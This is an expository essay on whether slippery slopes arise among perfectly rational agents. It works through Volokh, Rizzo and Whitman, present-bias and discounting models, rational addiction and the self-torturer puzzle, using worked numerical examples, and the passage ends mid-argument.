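# Slippery slopes among rational agents: whether incentives and coordination are enough to produce them

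## The question and the agents it is about

A slippery-slope argument opposes a first step that is acceptable in itself, on the ground that it will lead to a later one that is not. Such arguments are common in law, politics and medical ethics. Opponents of gun registration warn that it will end in confiscation, and opponents of voluntary euthanasia warn that doctors will eventually kill patients who never asked to die. Critics often dismiss such arguments as scaremongering or fallacies, but Jefferson observes in *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014) that legal scholars have tended to take them more seriously than moral philosophers have.

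When people slide down a slippery slope, the usual explanation is a human weakness such as impatience, habituation or muddled thinking. It is less clear whether agents with stable preferences, full foresight and no biases would have reason to fear a first step.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, the blogger Scott Alexander set out the puzzle by imagining a conversation with an alien. Humans tell the alien that a ban on Holocaust denial would improve public debate, but that they will not pass one because it would be a step towards banning unpopular political positions or religions. The alien answers that they could ban only Holocaust denial, which would improve debate without the further bans they don't want.

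Alexander offers several replies, and in each the first step changes the later choice. People who give up their privacy may lose the means to resist a coup, though he doubts that this is a slippery-slope argument. A pacifist accepts money for pills that each make him slightly more willing to kill, a man playing a computer game keeps putting off bedtime by ten minutes, and small religions let the government ban the others one at a time. He concludes that slippery slopes exist wherever a policy affects not only the world but also "people's willingness or ability to oppose future policies".

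A commenter on the post wondered whether all of this depends on two flaws in human brains. One is hyperbolic discounting, an extra pull towards immediate rewards that makes people overturn their own plans. The other is the habit of adjusting one's beliefs to excuse what one has already done. The commenter asked whether a "perfectly rational" alien with neither flaw would still need to worry. One reply granted that such an alien was safe from hyperbolic discounting and value drift, but thought that coalition problems like that of the religions might remain. Another suggested offering the alien large rewards for making itself less rational, and a third suggested large rewards for changing its utility function, the numerical scoring of outcomes it uses to make choices.

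These replies are a sentence or two long and give no argument, but they raise two quite different possibilities. The coalition reply concerns many agents whose values never change, while the replies about rewards concern a single agent whose values might. A perfectly rational agent's values do not drift, but it might agree to change them in exchange for a reward.

The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, give the alien's doubt a more careful form, as three objections from the theory of rational choice:

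- The automaton objection is that slippery-slope arguments treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot resist doing the wrong thing.
- The imputation objection is that if a bad end really follows from the first step, its badness is part of the price of that step, and a rational agent would not have found the step attractive to begin with.
- The presentism objection is that whoever takes the last step will think it desirable at the time, and it is not obvious why today's opinion should outrank theirs.

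Rizzo and Whitman answer the automaton objection by noting that present decisions change the advantages and disadvantages of later ones. Their most important reply, in their view, is that it is misleading to say "we" can decide correctly later, because the later decision usually results from many people's choices. Both points hold for perfectly rational agents. Their main answer to the imputation objection is weaker here. They say that real decision-makers overlook distant consequences and that the argument draws attention to them, but a perfectly rational agent overlooks nothing, so much of the objection stands. However, the objection implies that the agent will count the bad end against the first step and may therefore turn down something that would have benefited it, which is still a harm caused by the slope. On presentism, they note that standard rational choice already judges by the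 values an agent holds when choosing. An agent can consistently want to stop its later self from acting on different values.

### What counts as a slope

Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between*, reports that there is still no agreed definition of a slippery slope. The most useful one for the alien's question is causal. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002 draft), counts as a slope any situation in which a decision A, which someone might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. A may lead to B in many short steps or one sharp change, and B need not be more of A. To cover a lone agent as well, "others" has to include the agent's later selves, where a self is the agent at one moment, with the preferences it has then. Rizzo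 and Whitman also allow for slopes with a lone agent, since some of the processes they describe could happen to Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, while others need many people.

LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, objects that Volokh's definition covers every argument from bad consequences. He would reserve the name for cases where a series of small, analogous steps leads from the harmless action to the harmful one. He is right to exclude cases like dropping a Ming vase onto concrete, where nobody makes any further decision before the vase breaks. But to exclude them, the definition only needs to require that someone choose the later step. It doesn't need to specify the number or size of the steps, since these affect how far a slide goes, not whether the first step affects the later one. A slippery slope, then, is a situation in which taking an acceptable first step makes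 a later, unacceptable step more likely, and someone has to choose that later step.

This leaves out the purely logical slope, which relies on vague boundaries. Its model is the ancient sorites, or paradox of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. In the moral version, A is acceptable, and if any case in the series is acceptable then so is the next, so B at the far end must be acceptable too. Jefferson reports wide agreement that this argument is invalid. A vague boundary shows at most that some lines drawn in the middle will be arbitrary. For example, a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30.

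Rizzo and Whitman illustrate the error with a scale from 0, the clearest case against some action, to 1, the clearest case for it. Suppose a court treats two cases as similar when they are less than 0.1 apart. It acts at 0.95, then at 0.9 because that is similar, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1, where it should plainly have refused. The error is to assume that if each case is similar to the next, the first must be similar to the last. A reasoner who keeps this in mind will not slide. Real courts may slide anyway, because checking every new case against the whole series takes effort. The slope is then causal rather than logical, because the effort of checking is what drives it.

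### The idealised agent

"Perfectly rational" bundles together several assumptions. They are worth separating, because a slope may need only one of them to fail.

- **Coherent preferences.** Above all, preferences must be transitive: an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the standard illustration of what goes wrong otherwise. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each upgrade. Starting with computer C and 100 dollars, he makes three trades and ends with computer C and 97 dollars. Some versions of the trap catch even an agent that sees all the trades coming, so foresight is no substitute for coherence.
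- **Fixed preferences.** They do not drift with time, habit or mood. They change only if something changes them, such as a pill the agent agrees to swallow.
- **Exponential discounting.** Each further day of delay cuts the value of a reward by the same proportion. An agent that prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days will therefore still prefer to wait when the thirtieth day arrives.
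- **Foresight.** The agent has correct beliefs about how later choices will go, its own included.
- **No reasoning errors**, and no shortage of time to think.
- **Common knowledge of rationality**, where there is more than one agent. Everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without this, a rational voter might refuse a good step merely from fear that the other voters will blunder.

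An idealised agent here means one that meets these conditions. It need not be selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, utility only represents an ordering of outcomes, and moral concerns can enter that ordering. The conditions also don't include agreement with other agents or any power to make binding promises. Both omissions matter because many remedies for slippery slopes supply one or the other.

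### How such agents choose

A naive agent chooses each step as if its later selves, or the other players, would then stop where it wants. A foresighted agent correctly predicts the later choices and takes them into account when choosing the present step. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins uses "sophisticated" for people who know that they will eat a jar of cookies if it is in the house. A naive shopper buys the jar planning to eat one cookie a day, while a foresighted shopper doesn't buy it. Both have the same weakness for cookies, so foresight is a separate property from freedom from bias, and an idealised agent has both.

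A small invented example shows how the remaining tools work. A landowner can let a neighbour lay a footpath across a field. Once there is a path, the neighbour can widen it into a road, but could not build a road otherwise. The landowner likes the path best, then the empty field, then the road. The neighbour likes the road best, then the path, then the empty field.

*Backward induction* means solving a sequence of choices by working out the last one first. Once there is a path, the neighbour will build the road, so the landowner is choosing between the field and the road, and keeps the field.

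An *equilibrium* is a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Two drivers who both keep to the left are in equilibrium, since either would crash by switching sides alone. In the field, the plans "refuse the path" and "widen any path" also form an equilibrium.

A position is a *stable state* if nobody who can move away from it wants to, given where the move would finally lead. The footpath is unstable because the neighbour can widen it and wants to. The landowner prefers the footpath to the empty field, but the empty field is still stable because the neighbour would widen any path the landowner allowed.

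A *commitment* is an arrangement made now that prevents or penalises a later choice. The neighbour could deposit a sum greater than the road is worth to him and forfeit it if he widens the path. He would then leave the path alone, and both would be better off than with the empty field.

A *focal point*, or Schelling point, is an option that people who cannot communicate expect each other to pick because it stands out. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock. Focal points matter on slippery slopes because a line that stands out is easier to defend, and "no vehicles" stands out more than "no wider than 1.7 metres". A *fence* is a line that the parties or selves are committed to defending.

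### Slide, stop or refusal

A slope can end in three ways. The steps may follow one another to the unacceptable end (a slide), they may stop partway, or someone may reject a beneficial first step because of what would follow it (a refusal). A naive landowner allows the path and ends up with the road. A foresighted landowner refuses the path, unless they hold a deposit from the neighbour, in which case they allow the path and the road is not built.

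The alien's question is usually taken to be about slides, and that question already has a partial answer. If one foresighted agent controls the first step and prefers the status quo to the bottom of the slope, it will never start down a slope that is certain to take it there. But it may accept a risk of ending up there. Volokh breaks the decision into how much one likes the first step, A, how much one dislikes the bottom of the slope, B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. Suppose the path is worth 10 to the landowner, the road would leave him 50 worse off, and the neighbour will widen the path with probability *p*. The landowner does better on average by granting the path if 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 50*p*, which means *p* is below one in six. A perfectly rational landowner facing a one-in-ten chance will say yes, and one time in ten he will end up with a road. Slides that are certain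 need a different explanation, for instance that the people who take the first step are not the ones who suffer at the bottom.

Refusal is easier to overlook because it leaves nothing to see. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish slippery-slope arguments from slippery-slope events and note that a persuasive argument may prevent the event. A society of foresighted agents might therefore never slide down a slope, yet still lose a great deal by rejecting good measures. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency. A majority may think A is good policy on its own, yet A may fail because enough of those voters fear it will lead to B.

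### Volokh's hypothesis

Volokh's 2003 *Harvard Law Review* article also contains the clearest statement that idealised agents have little to fear from slippery slopes. He argues that slopes are unlikely in a "stylized world" where voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for political decisions and have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In such a world, if B is unpopular today, it will be unpopular tomorrow whether or not A passes. Moderates who want A and no more can vote with the radicals to reach A, and then with the traditionalists to stay there. Volokh kept the claim when he serialised the article in 2022 as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*. In both versions he suggests that some scepticism about slippery slopes may arise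 because people commonly assume they live in this world.

He does not believe they do. Most of the departures he lists are limits on thinking, such as rules of thumb and rational ignorance, which means choosing not to study a question because doing so takes more effort than it is worth. But the list also includes multi-peaked preferences, and a voter who prefers both extremes to the compromise between them has made no mistake. So even on Volokh's account, rationality alone does not prevent slippery slopes.

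His argument also assumes that the same people, with the same values and the same votes, decide about A and then about B, though he does not include this in the three conditions. The landowner and the neighbour are both fully rational and have single-peaked preferences over field, path and road. The landowner still refuses the path, because the decision about the road will not be his.

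## One planner: consistent discounting compared with present bias

If the landowner could decide about the road as well as the path, he would lay only the path, which is the outcome he likes best. The slope disappears because he controls every step and his preferences don't change along the way. For an agent with fixed preferences and exponential discounting, this holds for sequences of any length.

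### Why a consistent planner keeps to its plan

Let u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on stand for how good things are for the planner at each date. At the start, an exponential discounter scores a plan by the sum

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

where δ, the discount factor, is above 0 and no greater than 1. The argument that it will stick to its plan then has four steps.

1. At the start the planner compares every complete plan open to it, including the plan of refusing the first step, and picks the one with the highest score.
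2. It carries out the plan for three dates and then reconsiders. Nothing it does now can change those three dates, so the plans still open to it differ only in the part δ³u₃ + δ⁴u₄ + …
3. Its present self scores those plans by u₃ + δu₄ + …, which is the same quantity divided by δ³. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.
4. So if some other continuation looked better now, the original plan with that continuation spliced in would have looked better at the start. But the planner had already picked the best plan. It therefore carries on, or at most switches to a continuation it rates as equally good.

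The steps don't have to be independent. Laying a path may make a road cheaper, and how good things are at one date may depend on what the planner did earlier. The planner counted those effects when it compared whole plans. The argument would fail if a step changed the planner's preferences, as the pacifist's pills do, because the scores at step 3 would then no longer be the old ones divided by a constant.

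Any foresighted agent that controls the first step can avoid a slope that is certain to end somewhere worse than the status quo. A planner that discounts consistently also has no reason to refuse a good first step, because it can take the step and count on itself to stop there. It doesn't matter whether this planner is naive or foresighted, because the naive assumption that later selves will do what the present self wants is true in its case.

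A time-consistent planner need not be prudent. Cheung (2024) describes time consistency as the property that preferences do not change merely because time passes, and a very impatient planner can have it as fully as a patient one. For example, a planner whose δ is 0.5 a year would accept a loan that is worth 10 now and will cost it 30 in two years, because it values the loan at 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5. When repayment is due, it may well wish it had never borrowed, since the pleasure is in the past and the cost is not. But it knew what it would have to repay, and it would also have approved of the loan a year beforehand. An onlooker might call the result ruin, but no later self overturned an earlier self's plan.

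### Bad luck

Under uncertainty, a plan specifies what to do after each thing the planner might learn, and the planner picks the plan with the highest expected score. Suppose a homeowner wants to retile a bathroom. If the wall is sound, the job leaves her 10 better off. There is a one-in-five chance that the wall is rotten. Repairing it would then leave her 20 worse off than not starting, and leaving it open would leave her 30 worse off. She would repair it, so the expected value of starting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and she starts.

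One time in five she finds rot, pays for the repair, and ends up worse off than if she had left the bathroom alone. Nothing misled her, since repairing any rot was part of the plan she chose and is still her best choice when she finds it. From outside, though, this looks a lot like a slide, because each step made sense when she took it and she would have refused the outcome if offered it directly. The four-step argument still works because the expected score weights each possible discovery by its probability, so the best overall plan must contain the best continuation after every discovery that might happen.

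She also cannot expect to be disappointed. Before she starts, she values the job at 4. Once the tiles are off, she will value it at either 10 or −20, and the probability-weighted average of the two is again 4. If she expected her valuation to fall on average, her present valuation would be too high and she should lower it now. So a consistent planner with correct beliefs may end up with a terrible result on one bathroom, but will gain on average over many such jobs.

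### Three ways to discount

The proof relied on each further day of delay cutting value by the same proportion. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with pointing out in 1956 that any other way of discounting by delay produces preferences that are inconsistent over time. The literature mostly uses three formulas. For a reward that would be worth A if it were immediate, the present value after a delay of D is:

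- **Exponential:** A × δᴰ.
- **Hyperbolic:** A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience.
- **Beta-delta, or quasi-hyperbolic:** A if the reward is immediate, and β × A × δᴰ if it is delayed at all, where β is between 0 and 1.

Beta-delta discounting is exponential discounting with all future payoffs reduced by the same additional factor, β. Setting β to 1 removes this reduction and makes the planner consistent.

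Ainslie compares the exponential and hyperbolic curves by adjusting them so that a reward of 10 is worth 1 at a delay of ten days, which requires δ = 0.794 and k = 0.9. At a delay of one day, the exponential discounter values the reward at 7.9 and the hyperbolic discounter at 5.3. At twenty days, the values are 0.1 for the exponential discounter and 0.53 for the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

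This shape makes preferences reverse as the rewards get closer. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter can have a reward of 5, or a reward of 10 two days later. When the small reward is ten days away, he values it at 0.5 and the large one at 0.85, so he plans to wait. When the small reward is available immediately, he values it at 5 and the large one at 3.6, so he takes the small one, even though he has learned nothing new about either.

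O'Donoghue and Rabin give an everyday example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). On February 1, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people would put the work off until April 15. With β at 0.8 and δ at 1, the discounted costs of the seven and eight hours are 5.6 and 6.4 on February 1, but 7 and 6.4 on April 1.

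Economists mostly use beta-delta discounting, which is easier to work with than the hyperbola but fails to predict some preference reversals. Ainslie reports that people who preferred 50 dollars in one year to 100 dollars in three years often did not prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 dollars in six. All four payments are delayed, so the beta-delta formula applies the same penalty to each for not being immediate, and it doesn't predict this reversal. The simpler formula is still good enough for most of what follows.

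Present bias also makes a planner willing to pay to remove its own options, which a consistent planner would never do. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention Christmas clubs, savings schemes that hold people's money until December. Ainslie describes pigeons that pecked a key whose only effect was to stop them from later choosing a small immediate portion of food over a larger delayed one.

### The late-night player

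*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a present-biased man who keeps putting off bedtime by ten minutes. He has work in the morning and wants to be in bed by midnight, but he is still playing his computer game at sunrise. Alexander compares the passing of time to the pacifist's pills, because both change what a person wants.

Suppose ten more minutes of play at midnight bring pleasure worth 3 and cause tiredness worth −4 the next day. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the player at midnight counts the pleasure in full and the tiredness at half, so playing on is worth 3 − 2 = +1. At eight in the evening, both were still in the future, so the player halved both, and the same ten minutes were worth 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5. The player therefore wants at eight to stop at midnight, but wants to play on when midnight comes. If β were 1, playing on at midnight would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the player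 would go to bed.

There are 36 ten-minute blocks from midnight to six. Each is worth +1 to the self who plays it, but together they are worth −18 to the evening self. The slide can stop before dawn if tiredness grows faster the longer he stays up. If each block he plays costs 0.3 more than the one before, the eighth costs 6.1. Half of that is more than the block's benefit of 3, so he stops at ten past one, still seventy minutes later than he wanted.

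Seeing all this coming would not help him if he kept the game by his bed, where he could still play at 12:10 after going to bed at midnight. Backward induction starts with the last block. The 5:50 self gains 1 by playing, so he will play. The 5:40 self can't change that, and he also gains 1 by playing. The same reasoning applies all the way back to midnight. A player who foresees that he will be up until six therefore plays all night, just like a naive player who thinks each block will be his last. Foresight gives him no reason to act differently, since he gains from each lapse whatever his later selves do.

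### Where foresight helps, and where it hurts

The result changes if going to bed is final, say because he falls asleep at once. Stopping now then prevents all later play. Playing a block still gains him 1, but each block he plays after it lowers his payoff by 0.5, as he values it now. Playing is therefore a mistake if three or more blocks would follow. Working back from six o'clock shows that the foresighted player is never more than half an hour from bed, and that with 36 blocks he goes to bed at midnight. The naive player expects each time to stop after the next block, so he keeps playing until six.

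Going to bed is now a task that he must do once and can put off, which is the situation O'Donoghue and Rabin study. In their model, a person must do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods. In each period she chooses only whether to do it now, and she can't commit herself to a later date. They compare three people: one without present bias, and two with the same present bias (β), one naive and one foresighted.

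*Naive QH Discounting* (2024), lecture notes from Duke University, illustrates the model with a term paper. The example has four dates and a β of one half. The effort of writing is immediate and grows as the deadline approaches. Let the effort on the four dates be 3, 5, 8 and 13.

The unbiased student writes the paper on the first date. The naive student compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5 next time, and waits. On the second date she compares 5 with half of 8, and waits again. On the third she compares 8 with half of 13, and waits until the last date, when writing the paper has a cost of 13. The foresighted student also waits on the first date. But on the second she knows that if she doesn't write the paper now, she will leave it to the last date. She therefore compares 5 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and writes it.

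Now let the same numbers be pleasures rather than costs. A bottle of wine would be worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 if drunk in the first, second, third or fourth year, and the owner can drink it only once. The naive owner waits for two years because he expects to hold out for the 13, but in the third year he gives in, since 8 now beats half of 13. The foresighted owner knows that he would give in by the third year, so in the second he would compare 5 with half of 8 and drink. Knowing that too, he compares 3 with half of 5 in the first year and drinks at once.

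| | Cost of the term paper | Value of the wine |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Foresighted | 5 | 3 |

Foresight makes people act sooner whether the costs or the rewards of acting are immediate, because a person who expects her later selves to behave badly sees less to gain from waiting. This helps when costs are immediate and the temptation is to delay, but hurts when rewards are immediate and the temptation is to act too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people in the first case and only to foresighted people in the second.

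A small bias can do a lot of damage. Suppose weeding a garden takes 100 minutes today and five minutes longer for each day of delay, and the gardener multiplies all future effort by β = 0.9. A naive gardener values tomorrow's 105 minutes at 94.5, so he puts the job off, and he does the same every day. After sixty days the job takes 400 minutes. A foresighted gardener will accept a delay of two days, since 0.9 × 110 is 99, but not three, since 0.9 × 115 is 103.5. He therefore never waits more than two days.

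Foresight can also lead a present-biased agent to refuse a good first step. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who would like to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break, but would want a second after watching the first. If she foresees this and acts on her preferences at each moment, she watches nothing, even though at every moment she prefers one episode to none. A viewer with consistent preferences would watch one episode and stop.

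### Are repeated lapses a slope?

The player with the game by his bed isn't on a slippery slope as defined so far, although he fits the usual picture of one. A slope requires that the first step make a later one more likely, and playing at midnight doesn't make him more likely to play at 12:10, since he would have played then anyway. By the standards of his evening self, he has made 36 separate mistakes that happen to come in a row. When going to bed is final, there is a real slope, because playing at midnight keeps him awake to play again, but then foresight is enough to keep him off it.

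Ainslie's work suggests how the lapses could be connected after all. People don't know exactly what they will do later, and they use what they do now as evidence. A recovering alcoholic who takes a drink has reason to think she is less likely to stay sober. The prospect of lasting sobriety was her main reason to refuse the drink, so each lapse leaves her with less reason to refuse the next drink.

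The player loses 1 by holding out at midnight. If he believes that by holding out now he will also hold out for the remaining 35 blocks, he expects to gain 35 × 0.5 = 17.5, so he should stop playing. Stopping is still worthwhile if it raises his chance of holding out at each later block by only six percentage points, because 35 × 0.5 × 0.06 is just over 1. But after he has watched himself give in at midnight, 12:10 and 12:20, he may no longer see a decision to stop at 12:30 as much evidence of what he'll do at 12:40. Once its effect on his expectations falls below that threshold, he plays on. This is then a slope, because the first lapse has made the later ones more likely.

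Ainslie compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's successive selves, in which each gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if none defects. A later self has no motive to punish an earlier one for giving in, but it may conclude that its own restraint would be wasted. Personal rules such as "never after midnight" rely on the same link between one choice and the next. Ainslie accepts that, on this account, a person's incentives don't determine what he will do, since two people with identical preferences may behave quite differently if one expects to hold out and the other doesn't.

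The theory also requires many choices to affect one another, and Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting makes this easier because distant rewards keep more of their value. The reward of 10 at a delay of ten days is worth 1 to both discounters. If three more like it follow at ten-day intervals, the series is worth 1.11 to the exponential discounter, barely more than the first reward alone, and 2.15 to the hyperbolic discounter. With ten rewards, the figures are 1.11 and 3.08. The player's 17.5 was so large only because his δ was 1, which meant that distant benefits kept their full value.

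Some experiments support this. Ainslie cites a study in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices between a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one. Many more students took the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once than when they expected to choose separately every few days. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water for three trials at a time. In these comparisons the experimenters tied the choices together, so the results are good evidence that bundling makes choosers more patient, but weaker evidence that people bundle their own choices by treating each one as a test case.

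Ainslie's slope needs both present bias and imperfect self-knowledge, and an idealised agent has neither. It already knows how its later selves will choose, so it would learn nothing from a lapse. Even if it were unsure of them, it would not be tempted to lapse, because with β = 1 each block is worth −1 whatever the later selves do.

### How strong present bias is

A β of 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic, but it is well below the average found in experiments. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimate β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). They find that present bias is stronger for effort than for money, but weaker for effort than for other rewards such as consumption.

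Estimates of β have moved towards 1 over time. An earlier version of *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), based on 62 papers, put β at 0.82 for money, or 0.87 after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.66 for non-monetary rewards. The newest synthesis, *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), is a bachelor's thesis from Charles University in Prague that covers 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. The plain average across all types of reward is 0.919, or between 0.95 and 0.99 after correcting for publication bias.

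*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) gives separate estimates for money and effort. It covers experiments in which people divide a budget of money or tedious work between an earlier and a later date, at varying rates of exchange. The estimate of β is close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. Correcting for selective reporting raises the effort estimate to between 0.90 and 0.93, but that estimate rests on only nine studies, and one correction method moved it to 0.99. The Prague thesis also finds that signs of selective reporting are concentrated in field studies and studies of real effort, so the true bias for effort may be weaker than the uncorrected estimates suggest.

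People who show weak present bias over money may still be impatient for pleasure. They rarely consume a payment as soon as they receive it, so a choice between payment dates may not be a choice between an immediate pleasure and a delayed one. The estimate for non-monetary rewards is probably the better guide to decisions about a late-night game.

The player stays up only if 3 is greater than 4β, so β must be below 0.75. At the 2025 estimate for non-monetary rewards he is exactly indifferent, and at 0.9 he goes to bed. In general, a present-biased agent gives in when the later harm is less than 1/β times the immediate pleasure. The harm can exceed the pleasure by up to about 7 percent with β at 0.938, about 11 percent at 0.9, and a third at 0.75. Average present bias can therefore lead people into many steps that are each slightly bad, but not into steps that are much worse than they look.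 If the later harm from ten minutes of play were 3.3 instead of 4, a player with β at 0.9 would count it as 2.97, just under the 3 he gains, and he would still be playing at six in the morning.

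## Slides by a lone agent without present bias

A consistent planner keeps to its plan, but the plan may lead to a bad outcome. The proof in the last section also assumed that the planner can rank the outcomes coherently and that one of its plans is best. Economists and philosophers have described several cases in which a lone agent without present bias reaches a bad outcome one step at a time.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

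Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) models a person who becomes addicted to a drug while maximising utility over a whole lifetime. Utility at each moment depends on current use and on a stock of past use that wears off at a steady rate. If the drug is harmful, a larger stock makes life worse but increases the value of the next dose. The person's cravings therefore change over time, although their ranking of combinations of use and stock stays the same.

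By their definition, a person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later. It isn't enough that a larger stock makes the next dose more attractive, because a rational person also counts the damage the dose will do, and that may grow with the stock as well. In the simplest version of the model, use feeds on itself only if

(ρ + 2d) × a > b

where ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, d is the rate at which the stock wears off, a is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of another dose, and b is how fast the harm from each further unit of stock increases. Impatience makes the condition easier to meet, but someone with ρ at zero can still meet it.

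If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold. Suppose the stock loses a fifth of its size each year. Someone with a stock of 10 has to use 2 a year to keep it level. If their best plan is to use 1.5, the stock falls to 9.5, they want less the next year, and eventually they stop. With a stock of 20, they have to use 4 to keep it level. If their best plan is to use 5, the stock rises to 21 and their use keeps growing. The threshold is the stock between these two at which use exactly replaces what wears off. Becker and Murphy call it an unstable steady state, because a small move away from it in either direction gets larger.

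A temporary event can push someone over the threshold permanently. One of their examples is the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Suppose heavy drug use would be worth 30 to a soldier during a year's posting. Afterwards, continuing would leave him 2 a year worse off than if he had never started, a total of 20 with a discount factor of 0.9. Quitting would leave him 25 worse off, so he will continue. He knows this from the outset, but he starts because heavy use is still worth 30 − 0.9 × 20 = 12 overall. Light use would be worth only 12 during the posting, and quitting afterwards would leave him 5 worse off, for a total of 12 − 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so he prefers heavy use.

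This has the structure of a slide, since each dose makes the next more likely and the soldier ends up in a condition he would have refused without the relief. But he accepted that condition in exchange for the relief when he made his plan, and his later selves keep to it. All the idealisations hold, and he is in the same position as the impatient borrower.

As evidence that smokers look ahead, Becker and Murphy cite a 34 percent fall in cigarette consumption per head in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The fall is evidence against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but it doesn't show that they are consistent, because a smoker who gave future harm three-quarters of its proper weight would also cut down after learning about it. A better test is whether addicts restrict their own later choices, which consistent planners never do. Some drinkers do this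 by taking disulfiram, a drug that makes them sick if they drink alcohol. So rational addiction is possible, but it probably doesn't fully explain the behavior of many real addicts.

The soldier also has no regrets, whereas many addicts do. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) explains regret with a model in which people have stable preferences and choose consistently, but don't know how susceptible they are. The drug harms some users more than others, and people learn whether they are susceptible by using it. If people have the odds right, those who turn out to be susceptible are like the homeowner who found rot in her wall. The paper finds that the people most likely to become addicted are those who are susceptible but were confident it couldn't happen to them. If that confidence was unjustified, their case violates the idealisation that agents have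 correct beliefs.

*Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (1998), a later model by the same economists, assumes that past use makes people discount the future more heavily. Consumption can then settle at either a high or a low level, which would explain why short-sighted addicts and far-sighted abstainers coexist. The model is still time-consistent, so people can become more short-sighted without breaking their plans.

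### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, yet the high settings are excruciating.

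At every setting the man prefers to go one further, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But he prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million, so his preferences run in a circle. If he follows them one pair at a time, he will end up in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to the start. Quinn thought most of us resemble him in some way. For example, one more bite of food gives us pleasure without visibly changing our weight, but many bites together do change it.

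These preferences are usually called irrational because no utility function fits them. If each setting scored higher than the one before, setting 1,000 would score higher than setting 0. This doesn't yet explain what is wrong with liking money and disliking agony. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss an explanation from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who deny that neighbouring settings are equivalent. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in random order and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent of the time. Since the ends of the dial feel different, some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, and he should expect slightly more pain at the higher one. At some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

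Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, gives a precise version. Each turn of the dial brings money worth 5, while total pain grows by about a third with each setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 to the pain and the eleventh adds 5.8, so an agent with these preferences stops at 10. If he kept going, he would be worse off than at the start from setting 16 onward.

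Real preferences aren't that exact, and Elson thinks this is why the puzzle is persuasive. "One more turn is always worth it" resembles the claim, in the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Both claims fail at some point, but nobody can say where. The best stopping place is a blurred range of settings, and the self-torturer should pick any setting in it.

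#### Can vague goals justify the preferences?

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer's preferences may be reasonable as they stand. They compare him to someone writing a book. The book would get written without any single hour of work, and on many afternoons the writer would rather read another newspaper article. But if she read another article every time she preferred to, she would never write the book. They call this a vague project. They think rationality requires her to do enough work overall, and at any given moment permits her, but usually doesn't require her, to work instead of doing what she would otherwise prefer. A pattern of choices can then be irrational even though no single choice in it is. The self-torturer has the vague project of living a life relatively free of pain, so he must stop somewhere, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular setting.

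Their best argument compares a choice in a series with the same choice on its own. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at which a sensible self-torturer would stop. Researchers offer him 100,000 dollars to take one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. It seems he may take the money. On the standard theory, though, anyone who should refuse a trade in the series should also refuse it on its own, because the pain and the money are the same.

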